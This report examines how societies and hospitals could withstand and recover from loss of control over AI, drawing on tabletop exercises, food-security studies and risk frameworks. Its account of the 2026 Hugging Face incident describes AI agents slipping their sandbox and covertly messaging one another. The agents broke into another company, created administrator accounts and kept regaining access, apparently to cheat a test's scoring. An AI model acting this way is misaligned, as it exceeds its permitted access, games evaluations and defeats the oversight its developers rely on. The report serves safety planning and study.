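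Technicians can check a program by its digital fingerprint, a short code that is calculated from the file and changes if the file does. If they recorded the fingerprint earlier and kept it offline, a match shows that nobody has altered the program since, but not that it was sound to begin with. If the coding agent that repairs the hospital's record software is under suspicion, the last trusted version may predate the supplier's use of the agent. That version would probably have old security holes, so the hospital might have to run it without a network connection.

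### Stocks against repair

Until repairs are finished, people live on stocks and whatever supplies still arrive. If S is the stock, measured in days of normal use, c is consumption and a is the supply still arriving, both as shares of normal, the stock lasts

T = S/(c − a) days.

If a ten-day stock is resupplied at 40% of the normal rate, full consumption shrinks it by 0.6 of a day's normal use each day, so it lasts about 17 days. Rationing consumption to 70% of normal reduces the daily loss to 0.3, and the stock lasts about 33 days. The 30% cut in consumption doubles the time because it halves the gap between use and supply.

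| Consumption | Supply arriving | Stock lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 130%, because people hoard | 40% | 11 days |
| 100% | 40% | 17 days |
| 100% for ten days, then 70% | 40% | 23 days |
| 100% for five days, then 70% | 40% | 28 days |
| 70% from the start | 40% | 33 days |
| 70% from the start | 20% | 20 days |

If repairs take 25 days, starting rationing after five days is soon enough, but starting after ten is too late. Officials may not know on the fifth day how long repairs will take, so they have good reason to ration early and relax the rules if the news improves.

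Supply usually recovers gradually, but the formula assumes that it stays low until the repair is complete. If supply climbs steadily from 40% to normal, ten days of stock can cover a 33-day climb at full consumption. With rationing to 70%, the same stock can cover a climb of about 133 days, because people stop drawing on it once supply reaches 70%. Rationing is therefore especially useful when the last part of a repair is slow, as it was in many of the American power cuts that Li and Mostafavi studied.

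Some essential supplies can't be rationed. Most adults can eat less for a month, but someone with type 1 diabetes can't safely manage on 70% of the insulin they need. Hospitals have to store more of such drugs or have first claim on new supplies. National averages can also mislead, since a country with enough food for ten days overall may have enough for 30 days in farming districts and three in a city.

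Hospitals can still face shortages after their wholesaler reopens. Every hospital will want to refill its shelves, and many will order extra in case the wholesaler closes again. If the wholesaler fills orders as they arrive, the first few hospitals may take everything. It could instead send each hospital a few days' supply, based on its number of patients, and let hospitals rebuild their stocks later.

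### Feeding people without industry

If electricity or industry failed worldwide for a year or more, harvests would shrink, because modern farming depends on fertiliser, pesticides and fuel. American crop production got only about 20% of its energy from electricity in 2012, according to *Critical Risk Indicators (CRIs) for the electric power grid* (2021). But the factories and refineries that supply farms also need electricity.

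*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2024) uses a statistical model to estimate how much yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat would fall worldwide if farmers could no longer get inputs such as fertiliser, pesticides and machinery. In the first year, with farmers rationing the inputs they had left, yields would fall by 15 to 37%, depending on the crop, and by 35 to 48% once those stocks were gone. Some regions that farm intensively would lose up to 75%, while most African countries would lose less because their farmers use fewer of these inputs.

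The model compares places that farm with different amounts of fertiliser and machinery today. A region that suddenly lost its tractors might do worse than one that never had them, because it would lack the draught animals, hand tools and knowledge needed to farm without them. Farmers might also adapt in ways the model leaves out, such as planting different crops.

*Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) examined how falling yields would affect trade in the same four crops, which provide about 60% of the calories people eat. In the scenario of a global loss of infrastructure, most countries lost 25 to 50% of their imports. In the scenario of a nuclear war that blocked sunlight, total harvests fell by a similar amount, but most countries lost 50 to 100% of their imports because harvests fell most in the main exporting countries. These figures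 cover only the effect of smaller harvests. If ports and payment systems also failed, or governments banned exports, countries that rely on imports would lose more.

If crop yields fell by 40%, a country could make up some of the loss by feeding people the crops it normally gives to livestock. Suppose it usually grows 100 units, of which people eat 65 and livestock eat 35. After the fall it would grow 60, which is close to what people ate before, if the livestock got none. The country would have less meat and milk, though, and would still have to move the grain to its cities without much fuel. Researchers also suggest planting more land and returning to animal power.

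The best-known proposals for feeding people after a catastrophe are less useful here. In *Feeding Everyone*, Denkenberger and Pearce (2015) asked how people could survive five years with almost no crops. They suggested growing bacteria on natural gas and mushrooms on wood, extracting food from leaves, and turning plant fibre into sugar, and concluded that careful planning and global cooperation could keep most people alive. But their calculations are rough estimates of what is technically possible, and several of the methods need working factories.

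*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines whether the United States could start making food without outdoor crops before its stocks ran out. It assumes no foreign trade but undamaged industry and infrastructure, so its results don't apply to a country without electricity. A government preparing for a long shutdown would learn more by testing whether its farmers could bring in a harvest and get it to a city using only the fuel already in storage. Gruetzemacher observes that no state has acted on the research into feeding people after a catastrophe.

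### When a fast recovery is a bad one

Faster recoveries score better on a performance curve, but they can leave the hospital as dependent on AI as it was before. Suppose the shutdown has cut its service to 40% of normal. An AI supplier offers to take over its records, pharmacy and staff rota and restore full service within a week. The alternative is to rebuild over 30 days with more staff and simpler software. If service rises steadily in both cases, the fast plan loses 210 percentage-point-days of service and the slow one loses 900.

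The slow plan might help more in later shutdowns. Suppose, again for illustration, that it lets the hospital keep 80% of its service going in any future shutdown. The hospital would then lose only 70 percentage-point-days of service during a week's recovery, compared with 210 under the fast plan. At 140 fewer per shutdown, the slow plan would need five more shutdowns to make up for its slow start. The hospital would therefore do better to restore service quickly and reduce its dependence afterwards, provided it does reduce it. That is hard to guarantee, because managers will feel less urgency once the wards are running normally. They could commit themselves before the restart by signing only a short contract with the supplier and setting dates for practice days without AI.

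A quick recovery can also leave too much power with a few companies or officials. If investigators have cleared only one company's models as safe, every hospital in the country might sign up with it within a month. A minister who took control of data centres during the emergency might try to keep it afterwards. Gruetzemacher argues that a recovery is inadequate if it restores infrastructure but concentrates power or closes off future choices. Emergency powers should therefore expire on a fixed date unless parliament renews them, and investigators should keep checking other suppliers after clearing the first.

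Recovery doesn't have to bring back the old arrangements either. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, the test is whether people keep or can restore the capacity for a viable future, which may involve different institutions and technologies. People can also hand decisions to AI systems and stay in control, provided they can still overrule or replace the systems and change the rules. The hospital could give a named pharmacist the authority to overrule the new system, and could switch it off for a morning in its first month back. If the pharmacists can't cope with the urgent orders that morning, the hospital has restored its old service but is no better prepared for the next shutdown.

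## What exercises and real incidents show about readiness

A hospital can test its readiness by switching off its AI for a morning and counting how many prescriptions its pharmacists process. A government can't do that with a whole country, so officials usually hold tabletop exercises, in which they talk through an imaginary crisis. These exercises can now be compared with a real incident from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and both companies had to work out what was happening, stop it and clean up. The officials and the companies had some of the same difficulties, especially in deciding when an event was serious enough to justify a stop and who could order one.

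### The Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Participants played the US president's most senior security advisers and had two hours to recommend a response.

In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit driverless cars, drones, robots, and the controls of water and power systems. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, there are similar attacks abroad, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

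The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese moves, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. A government can hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help in the same week, so a wrong guess in the first turn could have ruined the best response in the second.

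Players therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Backup systems for essential functions would also make sense regardless of who was responsible.

All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could do it selectively. They didn't know which systems were most exposed or what harm disconnecting them would do. Without a list of systems to disconnect, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. That list includes health care, but it doesn't specify which of a hospital's computers to disconnect or how long its patients could manage afterwards.

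Some players wanted civilians to help, perhaps even by destroying machines that might become dangerous, while others thought vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to recover. Building off switches into networked products also raised concerns about security and civil rights, and some players argued that the switches would have to be physical because an attacker might already control the software.

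The players said they lacked backup systems for finance, food and health care, a channel for talking with China about a rogue AI, and analysts who could quickly examine an unfamiliar AI model. Every group's plan for the second turn required large-scale coordination with companies and allies, but only one group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telecommunications they would need to coordinate.

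### Three European cabinets

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government had backed and funded the company that made it.

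People directed the attacks in this misuse crisis, so it is weak evidence of how officials would deal with an AI system that nobody controlled. It does show how they handle uncertainty about an AI model. They had no independent way to assess FlowGPT and had to rely on its developer, which had an interest in downplaying the risk. Acting against the company also meant admitting that the government had backed a dangerous product.

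In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable model with few safety constraints. It was open-weight, meaning anyone could download it and run it on their own computers, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer was no longer enough.

The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem, and afterwards they wanted thresholds agreed in advance. Somani and colleagues had found in 2025 that planning for loss of control lacked such thresholds too. The officials also had no basic review of how exposed their infrastructure was to AI-enabled attacks, so they couldn't decide what to protect first.

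### What talking through a crisis can show

Tabletop exercises are good at exposing missing plans. If 15 officials can't agree who may close a data centre, an exercise can reveal that in an afternoon without anyone having to close one. But participants don't have to start a generator, and when one says "we switch to backup systems", the exercise assumes the switch works unless the facilitator objects. These exercises can show that people want a capability, but they are weak evidence that it would work.

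The exercises are not evidence of how likely a crisis is, because their designers choose the scenario. RAND's designers decided that the AI would spread worldwide and that investigators would identify it within a week. The choice of players also matters. Of the 50 places in the four American runs, analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled 33, and current or former top officials filled seven. One run had 11 analysts and one government staff member, while another had 11 people from government and no analysts. It is somewhat reassuring that such different groups raised similar problems, although they were all responding to nearly the same script.

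*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, larger series of RAND exercises on a different danger, an AI-designed virus, with 119 participants in ten sessions. More sessions make it easier to tell a common problem from one group's preoccupation, but the exercises still test only discussion.

Operational exercises come closer to testing whether plans work. Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises* (2026) describes a two-day exercise in June with more than 5,000 participants responding to simulated attacks on rail and sea transport. The exercise was the first test of the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of private specialists that governments can call in. Emergency teams would need many of the same contacts and procedures in a loss of control over AI, but the exercise did not test whether those teams could work without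 AI.

### Who noticed the break-in at Hugging Face

The Hugging Face incident began during a test of how well OpenAI's models could exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. The agents got around both restrictions by misusing an internal store of software packages. The table follows OpenAI's technical report, except for the entry on Hugging Face's response, which comes from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Times are in UTC.

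| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left notes for one another and reached the internet | An OpenAI team saw some of this, but the leaders of incident response did not learn its significance |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's internal network | Responders traced an alert to the test, and on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the software store until it failed | OpenAI found that agents had taken it over, rebuilt it and resumed testing |
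| 8 July | Reached the internet again | OpenAI did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face's security team cut off network access on the 13th |
| 19 July | Took over part of OpenAI's own research systems | An alert came at 12:03, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37 |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI had at least three chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. Its staff saw forbidden internet access in May, and in June they knew agents were using the software store as a message board. The on-call staff who let the test continue had the relevant facts but did not treat them as an emergency. In July, responders fixed the flaws they had found and restarted the same kind of test, and agents were back on the internet by the next day.

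Hugging Face noticed the break-in first, with the help of AI that sorts security alerts. Its defences had also given warnings, but nobody put them together in time. According to noze, several security tools produced signals during the attack that the system did not rank as urgent. Much of the attack happened over a weekend. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face says it has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

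It took another week to find out whose agents they were. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but said it didn't know which model was behind the attack. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords among the files their agents had saved only after an alarm at OpenAI on 19 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those passwords after the break-in, and had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own records.

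By coincidence, the players in RAND's exercise also had to wait a week to learn who was responsible. Schneier (2026) says in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* that if the model had come from a Chinese company, the result would have been an international crisis. In the real incident, the delay did little diplomatic harm because both companies were willing to compare records and nobody was planning to retaliate.

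### What the companies shut off and rebuilt

On 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the test. During that time the agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from one of OpenAI's stores. The 30-minute limit that OpenAI has since adopted would have stopped the agents about two hours before they read the secrets, but only if staff had known what to stop. The alert was about unusual account activity, which staff linked to the test only later. OpenAI is now building a tool that can halt a whole type of test across the company, so staff would have less need to identify the exact source first.

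OpenAI blocked the test completely on 20 July, then cut off most of its research environment's internet access. It removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. By 23 July it believed it had shut down all work using the model mainly responsible and closely related models, and it had locked away their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Six days later, on 29 July, it found another version from the same family and shut it down. OpenAI had missed a version of its own model on its own computers, so a government that gives an order to "switch it all off" should expect some systems to be left running.

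Stopping the original agents also left some of the danger in place. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys that earlier agents had left in the software store and used them to regain administrator access. Neither group needed to plan this. After removing a suspect AI system, the imaginary hospital would also have to change any passwords the system might have copied.

Hugging Face closed the security holes, replaced passwords and keys, and rebuilt the affected machines. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. The agents had scattered pieces of code from their security test across the company's machines, and staff struggled to tell these from real malicious software, so when in doubt they rebuilt the machine. This is sensible for a company that can recreate its computers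 from stored copies, but it would be much harder with a hospital's scanners.

### Outside help, and AI that refused to help

Hugging Face called in outside forensic specialists and told the police. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike and worked with the maker of the software store to fix its flaws. OpenAI also invited investigators from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them.

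Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and far too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for repairs, so the times when OpenAI noticed and stopped the agents' activity come from the company's account.

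Hugging Face also needed AI to make sense of more than 17,000 recorded actions. The commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own computers, and finished in hours what they say would usually take days.

The analysis mattered for the repair because the agents had disguised much of what they took. According to noze, a simple search of the records found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. A company that relied on that search would have left most of them in use.

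Hugging Face concludes that defenders should choose and test a model of their own before an attack. This is good advice for most attacks, but in a wider loss of control that model might also be switched off or suspect. An emergency plan should therefore also list, in order, the steps investigators would take by hand if the work took days.

### Why this incident was recoverable

The agents' aims were narrow. Wijk and colleagues think they attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that agents with impossible tasks could cheat. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* notes that the agents rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed a route. But they apparently did this to finish the test, and there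 is no sign that they were trying to outlast OpenAI.

The agents used other companies' machines to run commands and store files, but they also still depended on OpenAI's computers to run their models, so OpenAI could end the whole effort by stopping those models. Many of the agents' runs finished early on 12 July without any decision to stop them, while the attack was still going on, and Wijk and colleagues could not find out why.

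The damage was also limited. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that appeared to concern security tests. The agents gained the ability to change some of Hugging Face's source code, but the company's review found no unauthorised changes, and its published software still matched its digital fingerprints. An attacker that wanted to do harm could have used the same access to tamper with software that other organisations download.

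Finally, everything outside the two companies kept working. The companies had electricity, telephones, specialists to hire and clean copies to rebuild from, and nobody's food or medicine depended on the affected machines. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" and says the company delayed some of its most advanced training runs in response. A company can tolerate such delays for a while. The incident is encouraging evidence about small, well-resourced recoveries, but it did not test the fallback modes that a hospital or waterworks would need.

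### Duties to plan and to report

Governments have begun to include AI risks in their emergency planning. China added AI risks to its national emergency plan in February 2025, alongside older concerns such as earthquakes and epidemics. Listing a hazard gives officials a reason to prepare for it, but they still have to decide who acts, when, and how to keep essential functions running.

European and American rules focus on reporting. Stix and colleagues point out that loss of control appears in both California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, allows 72 hours. Companies that sign the EU code agree to make a first report within two days of a serious disruption to critical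 infrastructure and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach.

These deadlines generally start when a company learns of the incident. OpenAI told Hugging Face the day it made the connection and told the public the next day, faster than any of these rules would require. But its agents had first reached the internet eight weeks earlier. A shorter deadline would not have shortened that delay, because the people who saw the early signs did not recognise them as signs of an incident.

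The definitions can also leave out near misses. California's law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, and the break-in caused neither. A company could reasonably be unsure whether other parts of the definition apply. Near misses offer lessons without serious harm, so regulators would benefit from requiring reports of them, perhaps with more time to file and no penalty for the event itself.

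Someone also has to combine the reports. The Paris Peace Forum argues in a white paper (2026) that policymakers know much more about what AI models can do in cyberattacks than about what attackers have done with them, partly because each organisation sees only its own part of an attack. In July, Hugging Face and OpenAI each had half of the evidence, and they put it together mainly because Hugging Face had published a notice.

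OpenAI is now writing rules on which behaviour its staff must escalate and who may pause activity, isolate systems or approve a restart. Somani and colleagues and the European officials had identified the same gaps in governments. A company can close them internally within months, but a government needs agreement among ministries, regulators and private owners of infrastructure.

### Paying for better evidence

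The largest sum promised for this work comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to health and AI resilience, without saying how much each would get. It counts technical safeguards for AI as resilience, so it is unclear how much will go to measures such as backup pharmacies or water pumps.

Public money for resilience is much scarcer than private money for AI. In 2024, the UK AI Security Institute launched an £8.5 million grant programme for research on how society can withstand AI risks. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $350 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, much of it for AI. At that rate, they would spend the British programme's budget in about a quarter of an hour. The comparison is a little unfair because research costs less than data centres. Hospitals also pay for generators and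 drills out of their ordinary budgets, and nobody seems to add up that spending, so total spending on resilience could be much higher.

Independent investigation also depends on companies' goodwill. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its work on the break-in, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The investigators acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their judgements about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. Public funding would remove some of this pressure, but investigators would still need a right of access.

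More money would be most useful if some of it were spent on finding out which measures work, since the evidence on this for AI is thin, as Bengio and colleagues found. The July break-in adds a detailed case, but nobody can repeat it with better alarms to see whether the outcome changes.

RAND plans to repeat the Robot Insurgency exercise with some groups able to identify the attacker quickly. If it assigned this ability at random, any difference between the groups' choices would be better evidence of the ability's value than the players' requests for it.

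A more practical trial could involve 40 hospitals that use AI to check prescriptions. Twenty of them, chosen at random, would practise without it every month for half a year. All 40 would then switch it off for a morning, with extra pharmacists standing by, and record how many urgent orders they checked in time. Technicians could test recovery separately by rebuilding a copy of the patient records from offline backups after a colleague had secretly altered a few doses. The test would measure how long they took and how many of the altered doses they found.

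Testing escalation would cost very little. An AI company or a ministry could send its staff realistic false alarms without warning, including at weekends, and measure how long it took to reach someone with the authority to stop the system. It would have to do this often, because even if 20 alarms in a row reached the right person in time, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in seven (at 95% confidence). That limit would apply only to the kinds of alarm tested.

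## How resilience and prevention combine

Money and staff used for fallbacks and drills cannot also be used to prevent a loss of control, so governments and companies have to divide their effort between the two. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) offers a simple way to think about this division. It examines what would have to go wrong for any danger, from asteroids to AI, to kill everyone.

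### Three chances multiplied

For a danger to cause extinction, a catastrophe has to start, it has to become global, and humanity then has to fail to survive it. Prevention works on the first step, response on the second and resilience on the third. The chance of extinction from one danger is

p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that a catastrophe starts, g is the chance that it then becomes global, and e is the chance that it leads to extinction once it is global. "Resilience" here covers only the last step, so its meaning is narrower than elsewhere. A hospital's fallback mode would mostly reduce g, by keeping the damage from spreading.

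If c is 10%, g is 20% and e is 5%, then p is 0.1%. Halving any one of the three factors lowers p to 0.05%, but the effect of cutting a factor by one percentage point depends on its size. Lowering c from 10% to 9% reduces p by a tenth, while lowering e from 5% to 4% reduces it by a fifth. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to ask which factor they can halve the most times with a given budget.

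A factor close to 100% is usually a poor one to try to reduce. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, the catastrophe will almost certainly be global, and there may be little anyone can do to contain it. It makes more sense to spend money on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies.

When every layer has a decent chance of working, a large budget should cover all three, because the best opportunities in any one layer run out. Suppose the first £1 million spent on a layer halves its factor, and a second £1 million on the same layer removes only a fifth of what remains. Spending £2 million on one layer cuts the risk to 40% of its original level, but spending £1 million on each of two layers cuts it to 25%. A small budget may be best spent on a single layer.

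The formula covers only extinction, but planners could include permanent disempowerment by replacing e with the chance that people never regain control.

### Why the average misleads

The formula describes one danger at a time, but loss of control can happen in very different ways. The table compares two of these ways, using illustrative figures and combining g and e into a single chance of no recovery.

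| | Accidental failure | Hostile takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it happens | 10% | 2% |
| Chance of no recovery if it does | 1% | 90% |
| Risk of permanent loss | 0.1% | 1.8% |
| Risk removed by halving either chance | 0.05 points | 0.9 points |

The total risk is 1.9%. If accidents and hostile takeovers never occur together, the chance that one of them happens is 12%, and the average chance of not recovering is about 16%. Halving either figure would halve the total, so better prevention and better recovery would be equally useful if they improved both routes equally, but real measures rarely do. Halving the chance of failed recovery from accidents removes 0.05 percentage points from the total, while halving the chance of a hostile takeover removes 0.9, which is 18 times as much.

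A government could easily miss this, because five out of six events would be accidents, and society would recover from 99% of those. Halving the share of accidents from which society fails to recover would remove less than 3% of the permanent risk.

There are good reasons to think the hostile route is harder to recover from. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the term "agency risk" for cases where someone or something deliberately tries to reach everybody, and they include an AI that kills people to stop them interfering with its aims. Unlike an asteroid, such an agent may anticipate the plans of people who stored food and act against them.

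Preparing for accidents may still be worth the money, because an accident that society recovers from could kill thousands of people, and the table leaves out those deaths. The same fallbacks might also help a little against a takeover, since leaders can order a shutdown on weaker evidence if fallbacks reduce the harm it would do. If that lowered the chance of no recovery after a takeover from 90% to 85%, the overall chance of no recovery would fall by 0.1 percentage points, twice the reduction from halving failed recoveries from accidents. Halving the chance of a takeover may be far more expensive than preparing for accidents, or nobody may know how to do it.

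### Avoid, defend, remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts possible measures by where they interrupt a chain of five steps: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads to users, people use it in a way that could do harm, an initial harm follows, and that harm has wider effects.

Most work on advanced AI tries to interrupt the first two steps, for example by training models to refuse dangerous requests. Bernardi and colleagues expect this to get harder as AI gets cheaper to build. One estimate put the computing cost of training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 at $4.6 million or more, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. They therefore focus on the last three steps, where society can avoid dangerous uses, defend against the initial harm and remedy its effects.

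One of their examples is a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers. Companies, governments and armies intend no harm, but they hand over decisions because AI seems faster or better, and the results become so hard to check that people need other AI systems to audit them. The initial harm comes when AI makes high-stakes decisions on a large scale without effective human oversight. The wider effects could include a few disastrous decisions by systems that do better than people on average, and eventually the loss of control over society.

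To prevent harm, regulators could keep AI out of certain high-stakes roles until trials have shown that it is trustworthy, much as they do with new drugs. As a defence, the law could require a person to approve some decisions, as a 2023 U.S. Senate bill proposed for launching nuclear weapons. Auditors could also check important decisions before anyone acts on them, and the law could protect whistleblowers. As a remedy, a government agency could remove a harmful AI system from its role, as competition authorities break up business arrangements that hurt consumers.

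Suppose the imaginary hospital wants AI to decide which patients get intensive care beds. It could avoid the danger by waiting for a trial, defend against it by having a doctor confirm each decision, and remedy it by taking the decisions back from the AI. Both the defence and the remedy depend on doctors keeping the skill to allocate the beds themselves.

Bernardi and colleagues offer these measures as examples and do not claim that they would work. The framework is most useful for finding gaps, such as a hospital that has three ways of checking its AI but no way of replacing it.

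### The case for resilience

Jackson points out that most resilience measures can help without anyone working out who or what caused an incident. That is a considerable advantage, given how much the players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise disagreed when they didn't know whom to blame. Many measures would also be useful even without an AI disaster. A hospital can use its paper charts during an ordinary power cut, and better defences against engineered viruses also help against natural ones.

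*No Place to Hide?*, a study of which places could best withstand seven kinds of global catastrophe, including nuclear war, pandemics and large cyberattacks, found nowhere that was resilient to all of them. Australia did well against the widest range, but it would still need trade and international cooperation. The qualities that protect a place often conflict, and some help with the immediate impact but make things worse in the longer term. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends resilience, particularly where prevention is difficult, but warns that unknown incidents are hard to prepare for.

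Resilience also doesn't require an agreement to slow AI development. Gruetzemacher considers this its main political advantage, because slowing down is contentious and nobody knows whether researchers will solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. A country can start storing medicine or fitting hand-operated switches now, whatever its rivals do.

But Gruetzemacher concedes that many measures against the worst cases may have little effect unless countries around the world adopt them. An international agreement on AI may still be possible. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to study the race between countries, and concludes that accumulating dangers such as misuse and misalignment could create the conditions for cooperation.

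### Resilience as national strategy

In 2026, several RAND papers made a different case, that resilience could serve a country's own interests in the competition over AI. Jackson compares the race to build advanced AI to a sprint followed by a marathon. The winner of the sprint starts benefiting first, but it also starts suffering from accidents, misuse and unrest. Over the long run, the country that does best is the one whose benefits most exceed those harms.

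He illustrates this with a runner-up that gets the technology later but has 5% lower costs. Suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year and costs the winner 98. The winner gains 2 a year and the runner-up gains 6.9. Even if the winner has a five-year head start, the runner-up's total gains overtake the winner's about two years after it gets the technology.

The result depends heavily on costs being almost as large as benefits, as they are in the two middle scenarios Jackson uses for the comparison. If AI cost the winner only 20 a year, the same 5% saving would be worth 1 a year, and the runner-up would need 400 years to catch up. He accepts that resilience matters less when AI causes little damage. He also sets aside the most extreme outcomes, so his argument supports preparing for frequent, survivable accidents more than for a hostile takeover. He says it is not an argument against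 prevention.

Other RAND work focuses more on war. A country that expects a rival to gain an overwhelming lead from AI may be tempted to attack first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on how the United States and the Soviet Union made their nuclear rivalry more stable. It recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, so that it can get through the transition to advanced AI without disaster whether or not it wins the race. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) similarly calls for a global security architecture that keeps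 competing powers reasonably stable.

A country that can survive a rival's success has less reason to strike first, so building that resilience seems sensible. But an AI industry that is harder for an enemy to disrupt may also be harder to shut down if people lose control of the AI. A data centre with its own power station could keep running through a blackout the government had ordered to stop it. Planners would need to protect such sites from outsiders while leaving their own engineers a reliable way to turn them off.

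### Who pays for it, and who else can use it

Companies may not invest enough in resilience unless they are required to. AI developers, like the hospital's drug wholesaler, don't bear all the harm their failures cause, and Bengio and colleagues point out that the benefits of resilience are spread across society. Jackson adds that businesses may hesitate to protect themselves if they expect trouble to reach them through other businesses that haven't done so.

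Suppose a hospital depends on nine suppliers, and each of the ten organisations has an independent 5% chance of failing in a shutdown. The chance that at least one fails is about 40%. If the hospital makes itself perfectly reliable, the chance falls only to 37%. If all ten halve their own chance of failure, it falls to 22%. Each manager could reasonably decide that improving reliability isn't worth the money, although all of them would be better off if everyone paid for it.

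Governments can change these incentives. Bengio and colleagues list tax credits, public purchasing, advance promises to buy a product, and company liability for harm. Insurance could also reward good preparation, if insurers are willing to cover AI risks. Jackson recalls that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, people feared insurers would stop covering terrorism.

Some of the money could also help attackers. An AI tool that finds security flaws for a hospital to fix can find the same flaws for someone who wants to break in. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Bernardi and colleagues reply that the most advanced AI systems are usually ahead of widely available ones, so defenders who get access first could fix flaws before most attackers find them. That would help little if the attacker were itself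 one of the most advanced systems.

Funders can reduce the problem by favouring measures that are of little use to attackers. For example, an American research programme called TRACTOR aims to translate old software into a programming language that rules out a common class of security flaws. An attacker gains much less from the translated software than from a list of flaws in the original. Paper drug charts and hand-operated water valves are of even less use to attackers.

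### Whether a safety net encourages risk

People who feel safer sometimes take more risks, which can cancel some of a safety measure's benefit. Researchers call this risk compensation. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) raises this concern about teams of AI agents. When software can easily undo the agents' mistakes, developers may try less hard to prevent them, especially if they gain from working quickly while someone else pays for the repairs.

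In the two-route example, a small change in behaviour could outweigh a large improvement in recovery. Suppose better preparation halves the chance that recovery fails after an accident, and lowers it from 90% to 85% after a takeover. The total risk falls from 1.9% to 1.75%. If companies then feel safe enough to take more chances, and the risk of a takeover rises by a tenth, from 2% to 2.2%, the total becomes 1.92%, slightly higher than before society prepared.

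Evidence on whether people behave this way is mixed. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises a 2000 review in which Hedlund concluded that risk compensation occurs in some settings and not others. Whether it occurs depends on how visible the safety measure is, how much people think it protects them, whether they have a motive to change their behaviour, and how much control they have over the situation.

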